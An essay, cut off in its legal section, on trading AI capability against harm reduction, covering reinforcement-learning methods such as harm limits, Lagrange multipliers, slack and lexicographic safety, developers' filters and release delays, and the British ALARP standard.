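# How Much Capability an AI System Should Give Up to Reduce Harm

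## The choice between performance and harm

Developers can often make an AI system less harmful by making it slower, more cautious or less able. A delivery robot can keep further away from pedestrians, a chatbot can refuse questions about dangerous chemicals, and a company can delay a new model while its engineers test it. These measures usually have drawbacks, because parcels arrive later, some chemistry students get no answer and customers wait. Capability loss is the performance or usefulness lost to a measure that reduces harm. AI researchers, lawyers, economists and regulators have proposed ways to decide how much capability loss to accept, and their proposals can lead to very different decisions about the same machine.

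### Why reducing harm costs performance

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that must push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its designers overlooked a rug on the quickest path, so the robot drags the box over it and dirties it. The owner might prefer some dirt if going around the rug took ten times as long. In a driving simulation by the same researchers, a car splashes water whenever it drives through a puddle at high speed. Slowing down prevents the splash but doubles the cost of that stretch of road, from one unit to two.

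When a chatbot gives up capability to reduce harm, harmless requests often go unanswered or get worse answers. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots, released Claude Fable 5, which was good enough at biology that the company feared it could help someone develop a weapon. Anthropic therefore added classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for risky topics and pass any request they flag to an older, weaker model. Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers would "sometimes catch harmless requests" and that they fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. The loss was uneven because the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries, as it explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A medical student lost most of what the new model could add to their studies, while a novelist lost almost nothing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic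 loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests stopped some users' sessions in the middle of a task.

Delaying a release preserves a model's capability but makes users wait for it. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of risk in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It did so mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading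 American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

A developer can reduce the same risk by refusing some requests or by delaying a release. Anthropic wrote that without the very broad biology filter, it would have had to delay Fable 5 by weeks or months. It could get the same reduction in risk by giving biologists bad answers or by making everyone wait. Capability loss therefore has no natural unit, and anyone comparing two safety measures must first decide how to combine minutes, test scores and lost sales.

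### Agent, policy, reward and expected harm

The technical literature on this problem comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical scores on its behaviour. An agent is whatever chooses the actions, such as a robot's software or a language model that can use a web browser. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The reward is the score it receives after each action, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, meaning the highest average over all the ways events could turn out. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the system's designer chooses whether to add up all rewards equally, give later ones less weight or take the average per step.

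This set-up explains why safety tends to reduce performance. Forbidding every policy that drags the box across the rug cannot raise the highest reward available on the task, because the best remaining policy was already an option. The highest reward stays the same if an equally quick path avoids the rug. Otherwise, the robot loses time. This argument assumes the room is fixed, but a person can rearrange it. Saisubramanian and colleagues treat such rearrangement as a separate remedy because it can remove side effects that no policy would avoid.

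Harm is often uncertain, so it too needs to be averaged. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. *TAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to avoid rare accidents, gives an example in which an agent can act at once or check first. If it acts at once, it loses an amount of reward Δ with probability p. Checking removes that risk but reduces reward by δ every time, so on average it is worthwhile only if δ is no larger than p × Δ. With a one-in-ten chance of losing 1.5 units of reward, the expected harm is 0.15, so a check that reduces reward by 0.3 is not worthwhile.

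Not everyone judges a gamble by its average. *TAP* also considers a user who minds rare large losses more than their average size would suggest. To that user the gamble is as bad as a certain loss of

(1/κ) × log(1 − p + p·e^(κΔ)),

where κ is a positive number that grows with the user's dislike of risk. At κ = 2 the formula gives about 0.53, and the check at 0.3 is now well worth its price. The agent, the danger and the cost of checking are the same in both calculations. If harm is certain (p = 1) the two methods agree, so the disagreement concerns accidents that seldom happen, and many of the harms that worry AI developers most are of that sort. A figure for expected harm is still the usual starting point, because it puts all the possible harms into one number that someone can set against performance.

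### The frontier, and a warehouse with five settings

Most systems have many possible settings. If one setting brings more performance and less harm than another, nobody has a reason to use the worse one. The settings left after ruling out the worse ones are usually called *Pareto-efficient*. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of test problems for safe reinforcement learning, applies the term to any method that no other method beats on both reward and safety violations. The efficient settings form a frontier, and moving along it towards less harm means accepting less performance.

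The whole comparison uses one invented example, in which a company runs a fleet of robots in a warehouse where people also work. The robots have five settings, from fast and bold (A) to slow and very careful (E). Task value is what the fleet's work is worth in a year. Expected harm covers injuries and damaged goods, and the example makes the large assumption that somebody has already put a monetary value on both.

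| Setting | Task value (£000 a year) | Expected harm (£000 a year) | Capability loss compared with A (£000 a year) | Task value lost per £1 of harm avoided, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | – |
| B | 980 | 60 | 20 | £0.50 |
| C | 940 | 40 | 60 | £2 |
| D | 860 | 30 | 140 | £8 |
| E | 700 | 28 | 300 | £80 |

All five settings lie on the frontier. A sixth setting with a task value of 930 and an expected harm of 45 would not, because C is better on both measures. The last column shows how quickly the cost of avoiding harm rises, from 50p per pound of harm avoided at the first step down the table to £80 at the last. Even E leaves £28,000 of expected harm a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) likewise concedes that nobody can reduce the risks of AI in general "to precisely zero".

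Real systems can also lose more performance for each further reduction in harm. *SafeMind* (2026) describes a controller for a four-legged robot whose level of caution can be adjusted. Raising that level from 0.5 to 3.0 cut the rate of safety violations from 1.82% to 0.58%, while energy use rose from 0.91 to 0.96. Raising it again to 5.0 cut violations only to 0.41%, and energy use rose to 1.04. The robot also strayed further from its intended path as caution increased, by 3.3 centimetres at the most cautious setting compared with 2.4 at the least cautious. The paper identifies a "knee" in the curve at around 3.0, beyond which each further reduction in violations takes more energy. Going past that point could still be justified if the violations were serious enough, for example if each one broke a bystander's leg.

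The evidence for language models is rougher. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, among agents trained in several ways, the safer ones tended to be less helpful, with a straight line accounting for 77% of the variation. Training for both goals at once produced another point on the same line. Yet some of the models that had supplied the training examples scored highly on both by looking up the relevant information and then offering the user clear options instead of acting straight away. The trade-off may therefore be specific to those training methods, and a better method might produce agents that are both safer and more helpful.

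With a new biology filter, Anthropic seems to have made its AI more useful without making it less safe. In August 2026, the company rewrote the rules that tell the filter what to block and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the new filter diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. If it stops as many dangerous requests as the old one, the trade-off itself has improved. But Anthropic checked only that the filter would "generally" still catch harmful and dual-use research, so some of the gain may have come from accepting slightly more risk.

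Developers now offer versions of a model at different points on this trade-off. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos scored 60.9%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the company kept this arrangement for the next version in November.

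### Who decides, and by what test

The table alone does not determine which of the five settings the warehouse should use. Someone has to set the permitted capability loss, and that could be the robots' manufacturer, the company that runs the warehouse, the people who work beside the machines or a public authority. Whoever sets it also needs a test for telling an acceptable loss from an excessive one.

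People often confuse the question of what test to use with the question of who should decide. When OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, the test was a level of risk that the model must not reach. OpenAI had written the test itself and, Axios reported, was rewriting the document that contained it at the time. An observer could think the test a good one and still object to a company assessing its own model. Vamplew and colleagues want engineers to train a range of policies and let the user make the final choice, because they think the decision is not properly the engineers'. Their proposal changes who decides, but it gives the user no test to apply.

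It also matters who suffers the harm. The rug's owner puts up with both the dirt and the delay, so they can trade one for the other without wronging anybody. In the warehouse, the company gets the task value while its staff suffer the injuries.

There are four main positions on how to choose:

- In much of reinforcement learning, the designer or user picks a tolerance to suit their own preferences, and the agent does as well as it can within it.
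- British safety law obliges whoever creates a risk to go on reducing it until the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk removed, a standard that goes by the name of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable").
- On an equal weighing of costs and harms, a pound of harm counts for exactly as much as a pound of lost performance, and a safety measure is worth taking when it prevents more harm than it costs.
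- Under limits fixed in advance, a public authority lays down how much harm is too much, and an operator cannot plead expense as a reason for exceeding the limit.

### A cap on harm and a cap on capability loss

"Tolerance" can mean a cap on harm (a harm limit) or a cap on capability loss. Under a harm limit, the agent gets as much performance as it can without exceeding a set amount of expected harm. Under a cap on capability loss, which Saisubramanian and colleagues call slack, the agent reduces harm as far as it can without giving up more than a set amount of performance.

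A cap on harm and a cap on capability loss are easy to confuse because they can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the warehouse company caps expected harm at £40,000 a year. Settings C, D and E comply, and the fleet runs on C because it has the highest task value of the three. If the company instead caps capability loss at £60,000, it can choose from A, B and C, and the fleet still runs on C because it has the lowest harm.

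If new sensors halve the expected harm at every setting, B meets the cap on harm at £30,000, and the fleet speeds up to B under that rule. Under the cap on capability loss, it stays at C, where expected harm is now £20,000. The company therefore uses part of the improvement for extra performance under the first rule, and all of it for safety under the second. If the company instead learns that it had underestimated the injuries and that every harm figure should double, even E has an expected harm of £56,000, so no setting meets the cap on harm and the fleet has to stop. Under the cap on capability loss, the fleet can continue at C with an expected harm of £80,000.

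Capping either harm or capability loss leaves the other unlimited. A system with a cap on harm may have to give up any amount of capability to stay under it. Vamplew and colleagues therefore doubt that a mining company should treat its delivery contracts as unbreakable constraints, since its managers might accept a breach if the gain were large enough. If capability loss is capped instead, the system may cause any amount of harm when avoiding it would take more capability than the cap allows.

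Both caps also encourage the agent to use its whole allowance. With a permitted loss of £300,000, the fleet would run on E and give up £160,000 more than on D to avoid only £2,000 of harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in their own method, which uses all the slack to reduce side effects "even if the improvement in NSE [negative side effects] is minimal". A cap on harm has the opposite fault. At a cap of £60,000, the fleet would settle on B, although moving to C would remove a third of the remaining harm for about 4% of the task value. Some researchers use a penalty weight instead of a cap. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent maximises the outcome minus the rate of harm multiplied by a fixed number, which someone still has to choose.

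## Letting the designer or user choose a tolerance

Reinforcement-learning researchers usually let the designer or user set the harm limit, penalty weight or slack, and build an agent that can work with the chosen value. There are good reasons for this division of work, at least when the harm is small and falls on the person who chooses.

### Why the choice might belong to the user

A robot's user often knows things its designer could not have known. One household may have a cheap rug and be in a hurry, while another has an heirloom rug and plenty of time. A tolerance fixed at the factory would be wrong for one of them. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore treat tolerance of side effects as specific to the user and the setting. The right tolerance can also change during a single journey. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and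 colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that works to one harm limit on an empty highway and another in a crowded city.

A tolerance also spares the user from converting harm and delay into a common unit. The robot's delay is measured in seconds and the damage to the rug as a cleaning bill, so adding them requires knowing how much money a second is worth. With a slack of thirty seconds, the agent uses time alone to decide which routes are quick enough, then picks the one among them that leaves the least dirt on the rug. Most people could probably say how much longer they would wait for a clean rug more easily than they could put a price on each second of delay.

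The third advantage is a guaranteed minimum level of performance. A company that allows a 10% capability loss knows before it switches the robot on that it will keep at least 90% of the expected performance, provided the robot's model of the task is accurate. Saisubramanian and colleagues compared eight methods of avoiding side effects, including their own, and found that only theirs put a bound on the loss.

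Scoring harm separately from the task also lets engineers reduce the harm without changing a reward they have already tested. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020), which first applied slack to this problem, gives the example of a self-driving car already tested for vital behaviour such as yielding to pedestrians. If the engineers rewrote its reward to deal with a minor nuisance, they might upset that behaviour and would have to take the car off the road to test it again.

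### A harm limit and a price that moves

The standard mathematical model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. The next state depends only on the present state and action, so the agent can ignore how it got there. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a second score, called the cost, which counts harm, and a limit on that score. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the agent's goal in essentially this form:

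maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_r is the expected total reward, J_c is the expected total cost and d is the harm limit.

A common way to find such a policy is to turn the limit into a price. The agent maximises

J_r(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − d),

where λ is a number, never below zero, that mathematicians call the Lagrange multiplier. Suppose the limit is 10 units of harm and the current policy causes 15. The bracket comes to 5, so at λ = 1 the agent loses 5 points for its excess. The training program then raises λ. At λ = 2 the same excess loses the agent 10 points, and at some value the agent does better by causing less harm. Once harm drops below 10, the program lowers λ again. If the agent would keep within the limit anyway, λ falls to zero and the agent attends only to its task.

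When training settles, λ is roughly the extra reward the agent could gain if the limit were one unit looser. Whoever picks a limit therefore also picks a penalty weight for harm, but learns its value only after training. In the warehouse, a limit of £40,000 leads to the same setting as any penalty weight between 2 and 8.

### A price that stays fixed

An engineer can instead choose the price at the start and leave it alone. The agent then maximises

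R − ν × C,

where R is the reward, C is the harm and ν is the penalty weight. This is simpler to program, and the engineer knows the price from the beginning. The amount of harm is now the unknown, because it depends on how much reward the agent can gain by causing it.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches in an early experiment on a small language model. It built on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. Developers usually collect one overall preference for each pair. Dai and colleagues instead asked annotators to rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings.

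The annotators agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 66.5%) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%). This gives some support to the argument about units, because people seem to disagree more about how to trade help against harm than about what is helpful or harmful.

A score of zero from the cost model marks the boundary between safe and harmful answers, and harmful answers score above it. Dai and colleagues would have liked every answer to score zero or less. That is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score instead:

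average C + d ≤ 0

In this formula d is a margin of safety, so a margin of 3 requires the average answer to score −3 or lower. Some answers can still be harmful if enough others are very safe. The multiplier moves by the rule

ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α × λ(old) × (average C + d),

where α sets the speed of adjustment. In the third round of training, λ started at 1, α was 0.04 and d was 3. If the average answer had scored −1 at that point, the bracket would have been 2 and λ would have risen to about 1.08. With an average of −4, λ would have fallen to about 0.96.

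To test the moving multiplier, the researchers trained other versions with fixed weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, compared each version's answers with those of the original chatbot. Weights of 5 and above made the chatbot safer but less helpful, and weights of 0.5 and below made it more helpful but less safe. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but the version with the moving multiplier still beat them. The researchers didn't try any weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, so they may have missed a good fixed weight. Finding it would have taken more training runs, which is a reason to prefer a multiplier that adjusts during one run.

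After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the researchers' own test questions had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the answers more helpful. The improvement cannot all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also added new human judgements, and from the second round the researchers attacked the chatbot to find questions it handled badly.

With the multiplier, the researchers still had to choose a limit on the average score, in place of a weight. They set it at 0 for the first round and −3 for the second and third. A limit is arguably the better choice to give a developer, who can look at answers that score −3 and judge whether they are safe enough, whereas a weight of 2 means little until training is over.

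### Planning with slack

Lexicographic planning ranks goals in order, so the second goal matters only when choosing between policies that do equally well on the first. Applied strictly, this would let a robot avoid dirtying the rug only if a clean route took exactly as long as the route that dirties it. In 2015, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib relaxed the rule by letting the agent accept a loss on the first goal, up to a set limit, to do better on the second. Saisubramanian and colleagues used this framework with the assigned task as the first goal and avoiding side effects as the second.

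The agent applies the slack to each decision. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then doing the task as well as possible. The agent may take the action only if

max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) × δ.

The left side is the reward the agent gives up by choosing action a instead of the best available action. On the right, δ is the slack for the whole task and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step of delay. Among the actions that pass, the agent picks those with the lowest expected harm.

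The factor (1 − γ) keeps the total loss within the slack, δ. If the agent gives up an amount η at every step, its discounted loss is η + γη + γ²η and so on, which adds up to η/(1 − γ). Setting η to (1 − γ) × δ makes that total exactly δ. With a slack of 10 and the researchers' discount factor of 0.95, the agent may give up to 0.5 at each decision. The rule is stricter than necessary, because it forbids a single detour that loses 1, even if the agent's total loss would stay well below 10.

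The user can supply the slack, or a computer can estimate how much the agent needs to avoid side effects altogether. Once it has information about which actions cause harm, the estimation algorithm takes four steps:

1. Find the best policy for the task, ignoring side effects, and record its expected reward.
2. Remove every action that causes a side effect.
3. Find the best policy that uses only the remaining actions, and record its expected reward.
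4. Take the difference between the two rewards as the slack. If no remaining policy completes the task, return infinity.

Suppose a car drives over ten stretches of road, two of them with puddles. Each stretch takes one unit of time at full speed, so the quickest drive takes 10. If the algorithm removes the option of driving fast through a puddle, the car must slow down twice, which adds one unit each time and brings the total to 12. Ignoring discounting, the slack is 2. If a detour around both puddles added only one unit, the algorithm would find it in the third step and return a slack of 1.

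The researchers prove that no smaller slack would allow a harmless policy. The third step finds the best harmless policy, so any policy that loses less must include at least one harmful action. The proof assumes exact solutions to both planning problems. If the solutions are approximate, the estimated slack may be wrong, but the agent still plans to reduce harm within whatever slack it has.

### The box and the puddles

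Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on their box-pushing robot and their simulated car, using five maps of 15 by 15 squares for each. Every move took the robot one unit of time. Pushing the box over one kind of surface caused a severe side effect, with a penalty of 10, and pushing it over another kind caused a mild one, with a penalty of 5. The car received a penalty of 10 for a splash if a pedestrian was nearby and 5 if not.

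The agents did not know about these penalties at the start. Some learned from simulated human feedback, for example by asking whether an action was acceptable, and others learned by trying actions out. After 500 questions, harm was greatly reduced when the agent was told the exact penalty for each action it asked about, or when a strict supervisor rejected every action with a side effect. A lenient supervisor rejected only actions with severe side effects, so the agent did not learn about the mild ones. The user's tolerance therefore affects the agent through both the slack and the side effects the user chooses to report as harm.

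The researchers then gave the agents between 40% and 100% of the slack the algorithm had calculated. Harm tended to fall as the slack grew, while performance on the main task changed only a little. They also tried a version of the penalty-weight method, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9, and reported results for 0.8 because it had struck the best balance in training. This method performed poorly when the agent had to learn about the harm from feedback, but with perfect information it sometimes did about as well as the best possible agent. The poor results seem to have come more from errors in what the agent knew about harm than from the use of a weight.

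On some maps the robot had no clean route, so the algorithm returned infinity and the researchers had to choose a slack themselves. They chose 15% of the task's expected cost because the slack calculated for maps with a clean route was typically within that limit. This would let a robot with a 20-move route take up to 23 moves. With that slack, the robot could still reduce the harm by choosing mildly damaging surfaces over severely damaging ones. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* mentions similar results for driving, but in 2022 the researchers left driving out of this test because the car can always avoid a splash by slowing down.

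A tolerance of 15% is reasonable for an experiment, but it is weak evidence about how much capability to give up. It measures how far out of its way a simulated robot had to go on maps where it could avoid all harm. On a map with longer detours, the same reasoning would have produced a larger number, even if the owner cared no more about the rug. The length of the detour doesn't determine how much avoiding the harm is worth. The owner, or someone else who has a view on how bad a dirty rug is, has to decide that.

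Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but "not safety-critical", that always follow from the actions that cause them, and that do not stop the agent from finishing its task. For safety-critical effects, they think it can be right to suspend the system and correct its reward. The restriction matters because the method puts the task first and reduces harm only within a fixed allowance of lost time. That is acceptable when the harm is a dirty rug, but it would be a poor way to protect the warehouse staff from broken bones.

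Even the driving test weakens the argument for leaving the choice to the user, because the car's owner sets the slack and the person who gets wet is a pedestrian who has no say in it.

### Where the number comes from

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) describes the harm limit in a constrained Markov decision process as "manually chosen" and says it often needs a lot of tuning and some prior knowledge of the environment. To tune the limit, a designer needs some way to tell a good value from a bad one. In practice the designer might watch the robot at several limits and keep the one at which its behaviour looks right. The limit then only records the designer's own view of acceptable behaviour.

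Recording the judgement is still useful because other people can then see the number, object to it and hold the system to it. But the mathematics doesn't justify the number, and a limit of 40 may look precise even if it is based only on an engineer's impression.

A badly chosen slack can waste a lot of performance because the agent uses its whole allowance. Saisubramanian and colleagues give an example in which an agent with a slack of 25% of its best possible reward still causes an expected penalty of 3. Raising the slack to 50% removes that penalty, but the agent would give up another 25% of its best possible reward to avoid a penalty smaller than the one for a single mild splash in their driving test.

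A user could avoid the waste by trying several values of slack and stopping when a further increase no longer seemed worthwhile. To judge that, the user would have to decide how much reward to give up to prevent one unit of harm, which is the comparison slack was meant to make unnecessary. Setting a tolerance therefore postpones this decision until the user asks whether the tolerance is sensible.

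Saisubramanian and colleagues themselves weigh harm directly against effort in another part of their 2022 paper, where a person rearranges the room to help the robot. The person chooses the change that most reduces the penalty after subtracting the effort of making it, and the researchers assume that effort and penalty are measured in the same units. If someone can compare the trouble of moving a rug with the harm of dirtying it, they can presumably also compare that harm with a short delay.

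The slack algorithm partly addresses the complaint that users pick their number blindly. Before choosing, the owner can learn whether a clean rug would take the robot three extra moves or thirty. But the algorithm calculates only the slack needed to avoid all harm, and the owner must still decide whether that is worth the extra moves. An owner who always accepted the estimate would be asking for zero harm however long the robot took, even if its route took ten times as long. The researchers therefore let the user set a lower slack when the estimate is "beyond the user tolerance", which makes the number a personal choice again. When some harm is unavoidable, the algorithm gives the user no finite number.

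### One policy for many limits

A badly chosen limit does less damage if the user can easily change it. Most methods fix the limit during training, so a user who wants a different one has to train a new policy. Yao and colleagues developed an agent that takes the limit as an input alongside its observations and adjusts its behaviour accordingly.

They trained the agent at limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested it at thirteen limits between 10 and 70. In the simulations, a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged robot had to move fast between two boundaries or travel in a circle without leaving a safe area. The cost counted violations, such as crossing a boundary. For comparison, the researchers also trained separate policies at a few limits and blended the two policies whose limits were nearest the one they wanted.

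| Method | Limits used in training | Average reward | Average amount by which harm exceeded the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy that takes the limit as an input | 3 | 551.5 | 0.69 |
| Blend of separate policies | 3 | 500.8 | 16.72 |
| Blend of separate policies | 6 | 506.5 | 12.49 |

These averages cover the four tasks with the ball, the car and the drone. The four-legged robot was an exception. Its single policy exceeded the limit by an average of 3.13, while the blended one exceeded it by only 0.22 and earned about 5% less reward. An excess of 3 matters little at a limit of 70 but a good deal at a limit of 10, so a user who chose the strictest limit could not be sure the system would stay within it.

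A dial of this kind is much better for the user. The warehouse manager could watch the robots at several settings before choosing one, instead of guessing a number beforehand, and could tighten the limit when a school party visits. But the dial doesn't show which setting is acceptable, and it makes a looser limit as easy to choose as a stricter one. A "knee" like the one in *SafeMind* shows where further safety starts to require a greater loss of capability, but the user still has to decide whether to accept that loss.

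### Refusing to trade safety at all

Some researchers avoid choosing a tolerance by setting it to zero. Ganai and colleagues object that designers usually set the limit on harm above zero, which they argue makes no sense for something like collision avoidance. Their agent must cause no harm from any starting point where a harmless policy exists. From other starting points, it must cause as little harm as possible and return to safety if it can.

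This works well when the agent knows exactly what each action will do. When outcomes are uncertain, even the safest policy usually has some chance of causing harm, and Ganai and colleagues concede that strictly dividing states into safe and unsafe then becomes too conservative to be practical. They therefore estimate the probability that the safest policy will eventually cause harm. The higher that probability, the more weight their agent gives to limiting the damage and the less it gives to its task.

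Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, defend a strict order of priorities from first principles. They begin with four conditions that economists have long used to define rational preferences between gambles:

- **Completeness:** of any two gambles, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
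- **Independence:** adding the same chance of the same third outcome to two gambles does not change which one the person prefers.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone who meets all four conditions acts as if maximising the average of a single score. That score can include a suitably weighted penalty for harm. In 1954 Hausner showed that someone who meets all but continuity acts as if maximising a list of scores in strict order, considering the second only when the first is tied.

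Continuity is the condition a person would reject if they refused to trade away safety. It implies that they would give up a certain £1 for a very likely £100 and a chance of a fatal accident, if that chance were small enough. Shakerinava and colleagues replace continuity with a condition called "Safety First", under which one outcome is so bad that a gamble with any chance of it is worse than every gamble without it. They keep continuity for choices among safe outcomes.

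They prove that an agent with these preferences needs exactly two scores, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward. The agent compares its options by safety first and considers reward only when the safety probabilities are equal. In their illustration, an agent on a small map gives up a large reward on the right because the path on the left is safer. From another starting point, both paths are equally safe, so the agent goes right for the reward.

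An advantage of the strict order is that, under standard assumptions, one policy is best from every starting point and never needs to choose actions at random. In a constrained Markov decision process, the best policy may depend on where the agent starts, and the agent may have to choose actions at random to use up its harm limit exactly. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute this difference to the harm limit breaking the independence condition as well as continuity.

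The argument from Shakerinava and colleagues does little to support the slack method, although both use the word "lexicographic". Saisubramanian and colleagues put the task first and side effects second. Shakerinava and colleagues put safety first and allow no slack, so their rule would choose E for the warehouse to avoid the last £2,000 of harm.

Slack can also produce choices that no fixed order of preference would. Suppose the quickest route for the box takes 20 moves and crosses the rug, a clean route takes 23, and the slack is 3 moves for the whole task. The robot takes the clean route. The owner then moves a chair, which opens an 18-move route that dirties the rug just as much. The robot may now take at most 21 moves, so it can't use the clean route and dirties the rug. The clean route still takes 23 moves and the owner feels the same about the rug. The robot's behaviour changed only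 because slack is measured from the quickest route available. An agent with a strict order of priorities would not make this switch, because its ranking of two routes does not depend on what other routes exist.

The strict order achieves this consistency, but the agent's task would hardly affect its choices. Nearly every useful action carries some risk, and two actions will seldom carry exactly the same risk, so an agent that put safety first would choose almost everything by tiny differences in probability. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that their approach suits only goals that "cannot be traded off", and that such cases may be less common in practice. When goals can be traded off, someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

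### Can an agent learn its own limit?

Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, observe that earlier research on constrained Markov decision processes assumed somebody could define the limits beforehand. They think this is unrealistic for a self-driving car entering a country with different traffic laws, or for doctors testing the dose of a new drug. Their agent estimates the limit while it works.

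After each action, the agent receives a reward, a safety score and a sample of the safety level it should reach. The samples are noisy and can change over time, so the agent averages the recent ones. It also calculates a margin of error, which halves when the agent has four times as many samples. The designer can tell the agent to add the margin to the required safety level, which is cautious, or to subtract it, which leaves more room for performance.

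Zuo and He prove that the total shortfall in safety over T attempts grows no faster than about the square root of T, so the bound on the average shortfall per attempt shrinks as the agent gains experience. With a hundred times as many attempts, that bound falls to about a tenth, ignoring some slowly growing terms. The agent does about as well as one that knew the limit from the start, but it can break the limit while learning.

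This method measures a limit, so it assumes that a correct one exists and that the environment keeps giving the agent samples of it. Traffic law nearly fits, because a legislature has already set the speed limit and the car only has to find out what it is. The warehouse robots, by contrast, could measure how often they bump into people, but not how many bumps are acceptable. The designer also has to choose between the cautious and generous versions of the method, which is a smaller decision about tolerance.

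Vignola and colleagues take the limit as given and study how to keep an agent within it. Many earlier methods guarantee safety only once training is complete, so a robot could still harm people nearby while it learns. Their agent keeps a set of plausible models of how the world responds to its actions. It uses a policy only if the expected harm stays below the limit, with some margin, in every one of them.

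They tested a version of the method on a real remote-controlled racing car that had to reach a goal behind a pile of tyres, with a limit on the energy it could lose in collisions. The car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit throughout training. When the car was trained with a version that checked only the average prediction, it hit the tyres harder during training.

The mathematical guarantee requires a starting policy already known to stay within the limit, with some room to spare. This requirement could influence which limit a developer chooses. A developer who wants the guarantee but has no policy safe enough for a strict limit can search for a better policy or loosen the limit, which is quicker. If the developer loosens it, the method will guarantee that the car stays within the looser limit, even if that limit allows the car to hit the tyres hard.

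## The legal duty to reduce risk unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate

Under the British standard of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a company whose work puts people at risk must be able to justify leaving out any available measure that would reduce the risk further. It cannot simply choose its own risk tolerance. Whoever owes this duty is called the duty-holder. The usual phrase in Acts of Parliament is "so far as is reasonably practicable", which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats as equivalent to ALARP.

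HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's own staff, says a duty-holder should adopt a safety measure unless the sacrifice (in money, time or trouble) is grossly disproportionate to the risk the measure removes. It says this is not a matter of balancing costs and benefits. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly would not.

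Suppose all the harm in the warehouse example consists of injuries. Moving the robots from setting B to setting C loses £40,000 of task value and avoids £20,000 of harm. A company that weighed the two equally would stay at B, but the British duty requires it to move to C unless it can show that losing £2 of task value for each £1 of harm avoided is grossly disproportionate.

The bias towards safety has a moral basis when the person who saves the money is not the person who gets hurt. In a 1949 case about a cricket ball that flew out of a ground and hit a woman on the road, Lord Justice Jenkins could not see what principle entitled the club to make people on that road accept the risk. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, later ruled for the club because the risk was so small, but his objection has more force when the risk is large.

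HSE adds the practical argument that estimates of risk are imprecise and a bias towards safety compensates for some of the error. It also values the freedom the duty gives companies to choose how they reduce the risk.

### The roadway at Marine Colliery

The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in South Wales, was walking along a travelling road, an underground passage that miners used to get about, when a large part of the side fell and killed him. The rock contained a "glassy slant", a patch of hard, slippery material that does not bind to whatever is next to it. This one was a fossilised tree. Miners had occasionally seen others in the same road, but the trial judge found that no inspection would have revealed this one.

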